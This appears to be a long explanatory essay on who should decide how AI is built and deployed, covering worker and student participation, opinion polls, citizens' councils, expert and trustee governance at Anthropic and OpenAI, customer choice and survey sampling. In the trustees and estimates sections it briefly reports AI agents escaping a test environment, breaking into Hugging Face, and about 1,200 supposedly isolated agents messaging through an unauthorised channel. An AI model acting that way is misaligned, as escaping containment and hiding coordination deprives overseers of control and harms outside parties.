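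The union contract at the news company Politico required the company to give 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect journalists' work, and to provide human oversight when it used AI to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract through its use of two AI tools, one that produced live summaries of political events and one that wrote reports for subscribers. The journalists could enforce these promises because they were in a contract, but OpenAI's "formal way to collaborate" might not be contractual.

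### Measured effects of worker representation

"Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, found that giving workers seats on company boards had no effect on wages and, if anything, increased investment. The economists compared German stock corporations founded shortly before and after a reform of August 1994. Older corporations still had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but new ones did not. The best evidence therefore gives little support to employers' occasional fear that giving workers power will frighten off investment, or to supporters' hope that it will transform working life.

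Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found much the same in Finland, where a 1991 law introduced worker representation in firms with at least 150 employees. In "Voice at Work", they reported no effect on how many people quit and at most small improvements in job security, health and pay. Their interviews suggested that representation helped spread information but did little to increase workers' power.

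Both studies examine reforms that long predate modern AI and gave workers only minority seats or similarly mild rights, so they offer little evidence about what a right of consent or a strike can achieve. They do suggest that OpenAI's proposal, if it amounted to regular meetings with management, would benefit workers modestly and would not harm companies.

Evidence on AI itself is weaker. In 2023, Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke published an OECD survey of about 5,300 workers in manufacturing and finance. Workers were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions where employers consulted staff about new technology. Consultation may have helped, but good employers are probably more likely both to consult their staff and to introduce AI carefully, and a survey can't easily separate these explanations.

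### Students who help write the rules

Students have a lot at stake in rules about AI. A student falsely accused of cheating can lose a degree, and bad teaching software can waste a year. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?*, published in September 2026, describes six universities that let students help write the rules. People Powered, which promotes participatory democracy, supported the project through an accelerator programme that gave it an initial grant of $15,000.

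The American University in Bulgaria led the project and worked with Central European University, Bard College Berlin, European Humanities University, LCC International University and BISLA, a liberal arts college in Bratislava. Students discussed the risks and opportunities of AI with faculty and experts, then drew up recommendations. According to BISLA's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the college's students and staff spent December to March learning about AI through workshops, short courses and their own research before agreeing on a policy. The college has since begun using the same method for other policies.

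AUBG and Central European University held student-led workshops, and AMICAL's *Deliberating AI* describes difficulties with power dynamics, conflicting interests and keeping participation meaningful. Such difficulties are unsurprising when some participants grade others.

The University of Turku in Finland involved more students than BISLA but only consulted them, whereas BISLA's students helped to agree the policy itself. According to the university's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI*, 470 students from every faculty produced 258 recommendations in April 2026, which political scientists condensed into six messages for management, including requests for clear guidelines and training. One participant, quoted in the university's *Nearly 700 students participated in the Student Compass*, said that facilitation and an AI tool helped the group reach conclusions that all its members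 could support. The university promised to use the results in its guidelines.

In July 2026, 98 high school students from all 50 states met in a replica of the US Senate chamber and passed a "Students First Act" by 82 votes to 16, as NPR's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (2026) reports. The act would ban AI in all graded tests and let teachers demand an oral defence from a student they suspect of misusing it. Langreo (2026), in *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here’s What It Includes*, adds that the participants also wanted students and teachers to have a right to refuse AI. The act is not binding, but the superintendents' association plans to send it to 10,000 school leaders.

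The students' vote for stricter tests is some evidence against the worry that people affected by a rule will simply choose what is easiest for them. It isn't strong evidence, because school leaders handpicked the students and were unlikely to choose those who have chatbots do all their homework.

### Objections and replies

It's often unclear who has the right to speak for the people at risk. Partnership on AI warns developers not to treat one participant as the voice of a whole community, or to assume that a self-declared expert can speak for it. Unions and works councils have a good claim to speak for workers, since their members or colleagues elect them. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and a union has little reason to speak for a job applicant rejected by software. Campaign groups can speak for some of the people left out, but they usually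 aren't elected. A developer that hears from several groups and publishes where they disagree at least avoids presenting one of them as the community.

Consultation also takes time, and the people most at risk often have the least to spare. Partnership on AI describes "participation fatigue" among those who must repeatedly recount poverty or assault to one organisation after another. Paying participants is an obvious remedy, but it can make them reluctant to criticise the company that pays them. An independent body could recruit and pay them with the company's money, which would reduce that reluctance but not remove it.

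A company can also consult people just for appearances. *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI* (Park, 2025) warns of "ethics-washing", in which consultation makes a harmful technology look socially beneficial. Park led inclusive research at Partnership on AI when she wrote this, and she wanted companies to consult more. The timing of a consultation can help show whether it is meaningful. The Global Student Forum argues that showing students a finished policy shortly before its adoption is not meaningful participation, and the same is true of showing clerks a system their employer has already bought. Written reasons for rejecting advice also help, but a company can give good reasons and still do what it had already planned.

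The hardest objection is that giving extra power to the workers and communities most at risk could block changes that would do more good than harm. AI may bring small benefits, such as faster insurance claims or cheaper translation, to a great many people who seldom attend meetings about it. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot to lose organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little to gain. In the last row of the insurer's table, the combined interest of the people with less at stake is the larger one, though Young regards their views as a source of dilution.

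Supporters can reply that the company already has a reason to serve customers' interests, because it wants to sell to them. They can also separate the decision to adopt a system from the terms of its adoption. When each customer gains 0.6, customers gain 600 in total and clerks lose 500, so the gains could in principle compensate every clerk in full with 100 left over. The insurer could charge customers slightly more and spend the money on severance pay and retraining. It has little reason to do so unless the clerks can delay or refuse the system, which is a good argument for giving them bargaining power even when the system should go ahead.

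## The view that elected governments should speak for the people

German works councils can delay workplace software because parliament passed a law allowing it. Without such a law, workers get a say only where they can force an employer to negotiate, and job applicants and benefit claimants rarely can. A legislature can protect all these groups, and courts can make companies comply. Those who want elected governments to decide about AI therefore take "people" to mean the citizens of a state, who already have representatives.

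### A procedure that already exists

Anyone who sets up a new body to govern AI must first decide who may take part and how to combine their views. A democratic state already has an electoral roll and a rule for counting votes. The roll may be an accident of history, but using it means that no one has to decide afresh who may vote. Citizens disagree about AI as they do about taxes, and the losing side usually accepts the result because regular elections give it another chance within a few years.

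Voters can also remove elected officials. By contrast, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, the public had no part in either decision.

Finally, a law binds companies that would ignore advice. Facebook used to let its users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 88% of some 670,000 voters rejected changes that included ending such votes. Turnout was below 0.1%, so the result wasn't binding, and Facebook ended the votes anyway. Turnout in elections can also be very low, but a parliament can't abolish elections for that reason.

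Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, complains that a few private firms are writing the rules for American life without input from citizens. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, points out that the word "constitution" implies an authority that AI developers don't clearly have and that the public never granted. He asks what gives any process the right to bind a private company, and whether voluntary commitments can substitute for lawmaking. Supporters of elected government would answer that citizens have authorised their legislature, but no company, to make binding rules. Even a careful company survey of the public is only a consultation, and it does not bind competitors.

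### Support for regulation, distrust of regulators

American polls give this view mixed support. Three in four adult citizens told YouGov (2026) that they wanted more regulation of AI. A similar share of voters told Fox News (2026) that it was urgent, and in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two-thirds of adults thought the government had done too little. But in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), two-thirds lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and CBS News (2026) found similar doubts. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger survey that asked whom people trust to make decisions about AI.

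| Poll and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | Should AI be more regulated than it is now, and if so, how much more? | Much more regulated 48%, somewhat more 27% |
| Fox News, 15 to 18 May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | Extremely 40%, very 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June to 19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
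| Pew Research Center, 17 to 23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively"? | Not too much or none 67% |
| CBS News, 13 to 15 May 2026, 2,064 adults | Will US government policy "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways"? | Probably not 47%, certainly not 20% |
| Anthropic, 1 November to 11 December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |

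In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, so at least 51% wanted the government involved without trusting it to make those decisions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but YouGov did the fieldwork, and a company is unlikely to invent a result that ranks its own industry last.

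People can want a law and still doubt that the present Congress and president will write a good one. Pew Research Center's figures suggest that much of the doubt concerns who is in office. Between 2024, under President Biden, and 2026, under President Trump, the share lacking confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Republicans were already the more trusting party by March 2025, when another Pew survey found that 54% of them and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI (The Next Web, 2026). Trump had been back in office for two months, too soon for anyone to judge his record on AI. An election can reduce this kind of distrust among one party's supporters, but only by increasing it among the other's. It is less likely to reassure the 61% of Republicans who lacked confidence in a government their own party ran.

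The wording of the question also affects the answers. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, asked about trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI, and 47% of respondents had little or none.

Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI* argues that people turn first to state and local officials when something goes wrong, but the polls don't show that people prefer those officials to handle AI. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults who should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% the states, and 33% were unsure.

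### A council to choose model constitutions

The federal government can influence AI companies as a customer as well as a lawmaker. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using federal spending to give citizens a say over how models behave. Its People's AI Constitution Council would have 100 randomly selected members who together represent the country and serve for two years. Before starting, they would spend three months learning the fundamentals of AI and then the latest thinking on model constitutions, using materials compiled by experts in government and industry.

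The council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, non-profit research organisations, universities, and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would check the submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained under each constitution behaved. The three constitutions would stay in place for two years, but CAISI could call the council back to amend one if new AI capabilities made it inadequate. The next council could keep, amend or replace them.

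A company would have to train its models on one of the three to win federal contracts that set this condition. It could turn down the contracts, or sell other customers models trained to a different standard. Frazier expects few companies to give up such lucrative business, and he thinks large firms and non-profits would come to prefer models that meet the government's standard.

He wouldn't give the job to Congress, because a large share of Americans think so poorly of it that they would reject whatever its majority chose. He adds that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has raised the possibility that existing democratic institutions could shape AI constitutions but doubts that legislatures have the capacity.

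The council would still depend on elected officials to create it, fund it and make agencies follow its choices. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under Frazier's plan, 100 citizens, rather than the president, would set such conditions. A president who disliked their choices could try to take the power back, so the council would be much safer if Congress wrote it into law.

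Its influence would also depend on the options it was given. Developers have the most practice in writing constitutions, so their documents could easily fill all three places. A company whose constitution won would not have to change anything. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which gives the administration some control over what members would learn. Publishing the training materials and letting outside groups add to them would make that control harder to abuse.

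### Values from the public, details from experts

Kris Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, would keep legislators in charge and have the public advise them. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, thinks officials are often paralysed because they face so many AI issues at once, industry lobbies them, and they have little expertise of their own. He would have the public set values and priorities, so that officials know where to start, and have experts turn these into workable rules. He wants governments to routinely use citizens' assemblies, such as the one on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, and software that gathers the views of large groups. He sees Frazier's council as a possible next step, from public input to public oversight.

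Values and technical details aren't always easy to separate. An engineer who adjusts how readily a model refuses questions about viruses is also deciding how many biology students it will turn away to stop one attacker. Experts would have to bring choices like this back to the public instead of treating them as purely technical.

Rose argues that public input rebuilds trust, citing Audrey Tang's finding that reforms in Taiwan raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. The reforms may have helped, but Taiwan also elected a new president in 2016 and contained COVID-19 unusually well in 2020. Supporters of elected government could attribute the rise in trust to the election.

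### Whether to use a system at all

In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch advise state officials to ask first whether to use an AI system at all. They argue that too many officials accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and go straight to asking how to introduce it. AI systems now make decisions that can affect food assistance, Medicaid enrolment and disability payments for tens of millions of low-income Americans.

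Suppose a state has a backlog of food assistance claims. Officials who first ask whether to use AI can also consider hiring caseworkers or shortening the form, while those who ask only how to use it safely will compare vendors and argue about accuracy. It is easier to decide against AI early, because a state that has signed a contract and reassigned its staff will find it hard to go back. The Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE* adds that policymakers and the public should ask who benefits from a use of AI, who bears the risks and what limits to enforce.

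Ozer and Hirsch offer states several ways to organise the process, and methods for ensuring that officials follow it. Their advice suits elected government well, since officials would be choosing systems for their own agencies and voters could hold them responsible. But few people choose a governor based on the state's benefits software, and claimants are a minority of voters. Claimants would need a chance to be heard between elections, before the state signs the contract.

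### Borders, expertise, lobbyists and speed

A ChatGPT user in Nairobi still can't vote in an American election. Kenya's government can regulate the AI products sold there and negotiate with other states about the rest. But a company can abandon a small market, and no Kenyan law would stop a pathogen designed abroad with an American model. Treaties could help if voters supported them. Gallup found that a majority of Americans favour working with other countries on AI development, while the Fox News poll found voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone.

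Lawmakers' lack of expertise is a less serious problem. Few legislators understand how an aircraft works either, but they regulate aviation by setting goals and leaving the details to a specialised agency. Frazier similarly recommends that AI laws specify which outcomes to achieve or prevent, because rules about a model's design soon go out of date. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until it cut off the funding in 1995, and it could set up another.

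One Project's *How to Make AI* objects that lobbyists have learned to capture the political process, and it prefers citizens' assemblies to "popularity-contest elections". The worry is reasonable, given that in August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections. But a company that designs and runs its own consultation can influence it without lobbying anyone. An independent assembly is harder to capture than a legislature because nobody knows in advance who its members will be, but its recommendations usually go to legislators, whom companies can still lobby.

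Legislation is also slower than AI development. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out 19 months later. They added rules for general-purpose models, and the act came into force in August 2024. Frazier notes that by June 2026 Congress had passed nothing in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Legislatures can partly make up for their slowness by giving agencies powers in advance. Anthropic proposes letting governments block or recall dangerous AI systems, which an agency could do much faster than a parliament could pass a law.

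Even a legislature that acts early may not stick to its decision. Colorado repealed and replaced its landmark AI law, which Rose takes as a sign that lawmakers are struggling to keep up with the technology. But the legislature could equally have been correcting a mistake or giving in to lobbyists, and the repeal alone doesn't show which.

### How to test whether legislatures listen

Research on issues other than AI gives some reason to doubt that legislatures do what the public wants. In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy after controlling for those of wealthy people and interest groups. In "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that state policies matched majority opinion only about half the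 time. Neither study compares legislatures with companies or citizens' assemblies, which might do worse.

A fair comparison would start with polls on specific proposals about AI. Researchers could then see how often laws, company policies and assemblies' recommendations matched the majority, counting a recommendation only if someone acted on it. Some proposals could come from Anthropic's survey, which asked people for the three best ways to ensure that AI serves humanity. In that survey, 47% chose legal liability for AI companies and 27% chose slowing development for safety. Pollsters would have to ask about each proposal separately, because a top-three list doesn't show whether most people support a measure.

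Counting how often laws match public opinion could still overstate the public's influence. If the public and the AI companies agreed on 12 of 20 proposals, a legislature that always obeyed the companies would match public opinion 60% of the time, even if it ignored the public. The eight disputed proposals would be far more informative. If laws matched public opinion on six of them, and changed after public opinion did, voters would probably have had some influence. The timing matters because politicians can also persuade voters to share their views.

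American states are a good place to try this because their legislatures deal with the same companies but answer to different voters. If states where more people want strict rules pass them sooner than other states under the same party's control, public opinion is probably having an effect. Anthropic's survey is too imprecise for this comparison because support for government involvement ranged only from 63% in Hawaii to 81% in the District of Columbia, and the margin of error reached nine points in the smallest samples. Researchers would need more specific questions and larger samples in each state.

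## The view that experts, developers and customers should decide

Legislatures leave the details of aviation safety to engineers, who know how aircraft fail. Some people would go further with AI and leave the decisions themselves to experts, or to developers who accept a duty to the public. Others would let customers choose their own systems, so that nobody has to decide for everyone.

### Knowledge and the right to rule

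In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known modern case for giving more power to people who know more. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence in a murder trial, the defendant could fairly object that they had no right to decide his fate. Brennan thinks people have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, whose choices can also deprive them of money, liberty or life. He isn't surprised that voters are ignorant, since one vote almost never changes an election and studying policy takes time.

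The argument suits some deployment decisions. Whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus has a right answer, and a virologist is much more likely than a random voter to find it. A mistake could kill people who had no part in the decision.

David Estlund had already answered this kind of argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. But concluding that those people may therefore rule is what he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows which operation a patient needs still can't operate without consent. For Estlund, power over others needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A test of expertise might also select people who share a bias that nobody has noticed.

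Brennan replies that he only has to show that incompetent groups have no right to rule, not that experts have one. That doesn't help AI companies much, because his principle also requires decision-makers to act in good faith, and a developer's staff may own shares that gain value when a model is released. A citizens' assembly that spends weeks hearing evidence is also closer to an attentive jury than to the electorate Brennan criticizes. Estlund's objection would be much weaker if the public chose to delegate a decision. Anthropic's survey suggests that Americans would rather delegate to independent experts than to AI companies.

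### Whether the public would choose better

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of making an AI system follow rules from the normative problem of choosing the rules. Either experts in ethics or the people affected could choose them. Training a model on human ratings of its answers doesn't determine which group chooses the rules, because either could supply the ratings.

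The case for asking the public is that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a single right answer, so a developer can't justify its rules by proving them correct. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to justify the rules politically instead, by giving the people who live under them a say.

Supporters of public input may also claim that the public would choose better rules, since people know their own interests. Experts could overlook harm to groups they don't belong to, while members of those groups would probably not vote to harm themselves. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their interests, so supporters must show that this risk is smaller than the risk of biased experts. The argument supports asking people how a system affects their own lives, but not asking them about technical subjects such as virology.

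Another argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if each voter's chance is 45%, the majority in the larger group is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply when voters' judgments aren't independent, for example because they have all read the same misleading article.

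People who want experts to decide can use the theorem too. Eleven experts who are each right 80% of the time will reach a correct majority in about 99% of cases. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. Supporters of democratic approaches can't easily assume this about values, because their case starts from doubting that one exists.

### When a model's rules coerce people

Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in the argument that experts who set a model's rules may wrongly coerce its users. For example, an AI assistant might refuse to buy meat because its designers oppose eating it. To show that this calls for a democratic process, supporters must defend four claims.

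They must show that a model's rules can coerce anyone. A user whose assistant won't buy meat is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket if she can easily buy it herself or switch to another assistant, even though the restriction may resemble a limit on what she can do with her own bank account. The claim of coercion therefore holds only where leaving is difficult, as it is for benefit claimants, or as it would be if one assistant became the standard way to shop.

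The coercion must also be unjustified. Someone who is very unsure about morality can still insist that coercion is wrong, because people can be surer of that than of whether eating meat is wrong. A more serious difficulty is that experts could justify their rules with a method for acting under moral uncertainty. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose scoring each option under several moral theories, weighting the scores by how likely each theory is to be true, and choosing the option with the highest total.

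Suppose allowing the purchase scores 0, while refusing it scores +10 under a theory the designers think 30% likely and −5 under the only alternative. The weighted total for refusing is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the assistant should buy the meat. If the designers raise the 30% to 40%, the total becomes 4 − 3 = 1, and it should refuse. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the outcome, and Estlund would ask why the user should accept the designers' weights. If the user could reasonably reject them, the claim that the coercion is unjustified still holds.

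A democratic process must also be able to provide the missing justification. Any such process assumes values, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected may reject. Expert rule has the same problem, since someone has to choose the experts. A more serious problem is that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate AI effectively. If a majority then adds further rules, it coerces the minority, even though a fair vote gives the minority a better reason to accept them.

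Finally, supporters must show that experts could not prevent the coercion themselves. This claim is the weakest, because even if experts wrote all the rules, people could avoid the ones they rejected if several assistants with different rules were always available. The argument therefore supports giving the public a say mainly over systems that people can't avoid and over limits that apply to every system. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input in at least some cases, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

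### Developers as trustees

A trustee has a duty to other people but uses its own judgement to decide for them. Edmund Burke defended this idea in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament owed them his judgement as well as his hard work. An AI developer knows its models better than the public does, can act within hours, and can consider future people, who can't be polled.

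Anthropic argued for trustees on economic grounds in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and no way to charge it for harm. Directors who answer only to stockholders therefore tend to neglect that harm. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors weigh a public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Each has a separate body that chooses some or all of its directors.

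The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public in November, and on a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it must serve | Stockholders, people affected by Anthropic's conduct, and humanity in the long term, in a responsible balance | All of humanity |
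| Who appoints its members | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Its own board |
| Power over the company's board | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Appoints all the directors and can replace them |
| Power to block a release | None directly; it advises the board | Its safety committee can halt a release |

In 2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, was joining three other trustees on the company's trust. None of them holds equity in Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That is a fair reading, given its current members' backgrounds in economics, health, law and national security.

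The trust's control of the board is also less secure than it looks. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of seven directors. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of an Associated Press story, says that one of the four can't be appointed or removed without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. If that is right, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself.

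The seven co-founders can also dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a majority of shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could do this together to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a delay could be expensive for them, although they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

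OpenAI's formal rules are stronger. When its company directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' profits. Not For Private Gain expresses regret that this rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions, such as lobbying. The Foundation's safety committee has also used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had held up other models.

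But the committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee can't act on escapes it hasn't heard about, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told it about earlier ones.

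Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. The Foundation eased this problem slightly in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the Anthropic trust's first members. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

Burke gave up his Bristol seat in 1780 when he saw that he would lose the election. The public can't vote out either company's trustees, although the two attorneys general, who are elected, can hold OpenAI to its agreements. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when public benefit is costly. Trustees may pass that test, but their decisions still wouldn't show what the public wants.

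### Letting customers choose

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman wrote that a market lets each person choose the colour of his own tie, while a vote makes the minority accept the majority's colour. AI users can also make different choices. A religious user could ask for answers that respect her faith while her atheist neighbour asks for blunt ones, and neither would have to persuade the other. When a choice mainly affects the person making it, letting each person choose is better than holding a vote.

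But people often stay with whatever they are given. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, while leaving them free to opt out. They found in 2001 that 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change, who were free to join.

Similarly, before August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers had to select its slower "reasoning" models from a menu, and Altman said that only 7% used one on a given day. The figure rose to 24% soon after OpenAI began choosing a model for them automatically. OpenAI changed its usage limits around the same time, which may explain part of the rise, and choosing a model isn't the same as choosing values. Still, if users are equally passive about values, whoever writes the defaults will decide for most of them.

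Customers also need information that the seller may not have. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its product's effects on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not fully understood. Products can also affect people who are not customers, such as job applicants screened by a recruiter's software.

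Customer choice fails most clearly when the harm falls on a third party, such as the victim of a hacker who used a permissive model. Competition can make this worse. Kreps asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their safeguards as they compete with Chinese models that will probably answer anything. Users can reasonably choose a model's tone or how it discusses religion, but someone has to set the limits on hacking and pathogens for everyone.

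### Separating estimates from values

Rose proposes taking values from the public and details from experts. Experts would estimate how likely a harm is, and the public would decide how much of it to accept for what gain. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how hard it is to keep these questions apart. Whether Astra could break into a well-defended network was a technical question, but deciding how much hacking ability was too much to release, and for what benefits, required value judgments.

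Under OpenAI's rules for releasing models, an internal group of experts judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. This combines a technical question about how well the safeguards work with a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks is sufficient only if the remaining 1% is acceptable. Not For Private Gain says that the rules listed no safeguards for a model with "critical" abilities when OpenAI gave Astra that rating. The company had to work them out as the release approached, which was a poor time to consult the public.

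Even the estimate of risk involves values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't decide whether evidence is strong enough without considering how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the public will accept at most a 1 in 500 chance per year that releasing a model leads to a major attack. The experts' best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the evidence is also consistent with 1 in 100. The model is within the public's limit only on the best estimate, so the experts would decide the outcome by choosing which figure to report.

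The public could keep control of that choice by deciding in advance how to handle uncertainty, for example by requiring the cautious estimate to stay within the limit. Experts would then report the whole range of estimates. This would work only for dangers that someone had thought to measure. Before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. A public panel would probably not have set a limit on that. When something so unexpected happens, experts or trustees have to act first and explain themselves to the public afterwards.

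## How many people are enough, and how they are chosen

A company can hear from only some of the people its AI affects. How many it needs to hear from depends on what it wants to learn, and how it finds them often matters more than the number.

### What a sample of 1,000 can measure

If everyone in a population is equally likely to be in a sample, and everyone in the sample answers, the result will usually be close to the truth. The usual measure of how close is the margin of error:

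margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people in the sample and *p* is the share who give a particular answer. In about 95 of 100 such samples, the result will be within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters usually quote it for *p* = 0.5.

| People in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
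| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point |

The formula for the margin of error doesn't include the size of the population, so 1,000 people can measure opinion in the United States about as well as in Bulgaria. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people surveyed, so halving it takes four times as many people.

A sample that is large enough for one country may be too small for the world. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries that informed changes to the company's model specification. About a third of them lived in the United States. That leaves about 667 people for the other 18 countries, or 37 each on average, and even a random sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. If 60% of Kenyan respondents and 40% of Japanese respondents preferred a certain answer, the difference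 could be due to chance.

A larger sample with the same mix of countries would not make the worldwide result more representative. Suppose 60% of Americans and 40% of everyone else want chatbots to give political opinions. A sample that is one-third American would show about 47% support. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so the true figure would be about 41%. Analysts can correct this by giving each American answer less weight, but they have no answers to weight from the more than 170 countries the survey left out. Participants also had to read English, which most people in the world can't. OpenAI acknowledges the small sample and the selection bias, and calls the work an early experiment.

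Small groups, like the benefit recipients in the earlier example, cause a similar problem within a single country. A random panel of 100 people has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population. To have a 95% chance of including even one member, the panel would need 299 people. Measuring the group's opinion to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 members, which means a random sample of about 9,600 people. It is much cheaper to recruit members of the group directly and report their answers separately.

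### Why thousands of letters can mislead

The formula doesn't work for a sample of people who chose to respond. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won about 61% of the vote. The magazine had taken many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, which left out poorer voters, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply.

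Suppose a council asks its 100,000 adult residents whether AI should help process benefit claims. About 70% are mildly in favour, and 1% of them write in. The other 30% are strongly opposed, and 5% of them write in. The council receives 700 letters in favour and 1,500 against, so 68% of its letters oppose a plan that only 30% of residents oppose. If it advertises more and doubles both response rates, it will receive 4,400 letters, and 68% of them will still be against the plan. In a random sample of 300 residents, between 25% and 35% would usually be opposed.

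Signatures have the same weakness. A petition with 100,000 genuine signatures shows that at least 100,000 people supported it, but not how many would have signed the opposite petition. Signatures can be enough to put an option on a list, as in Frazier's plan to let the public nominate AI constitutions, but they don't show that most people want that option.

### How organisers choose a panel by lot

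Sortition means choosing the members of a citizens' assembly by lot so that they mirror the population. A simple random draw is not enough, because most people decline to take part.

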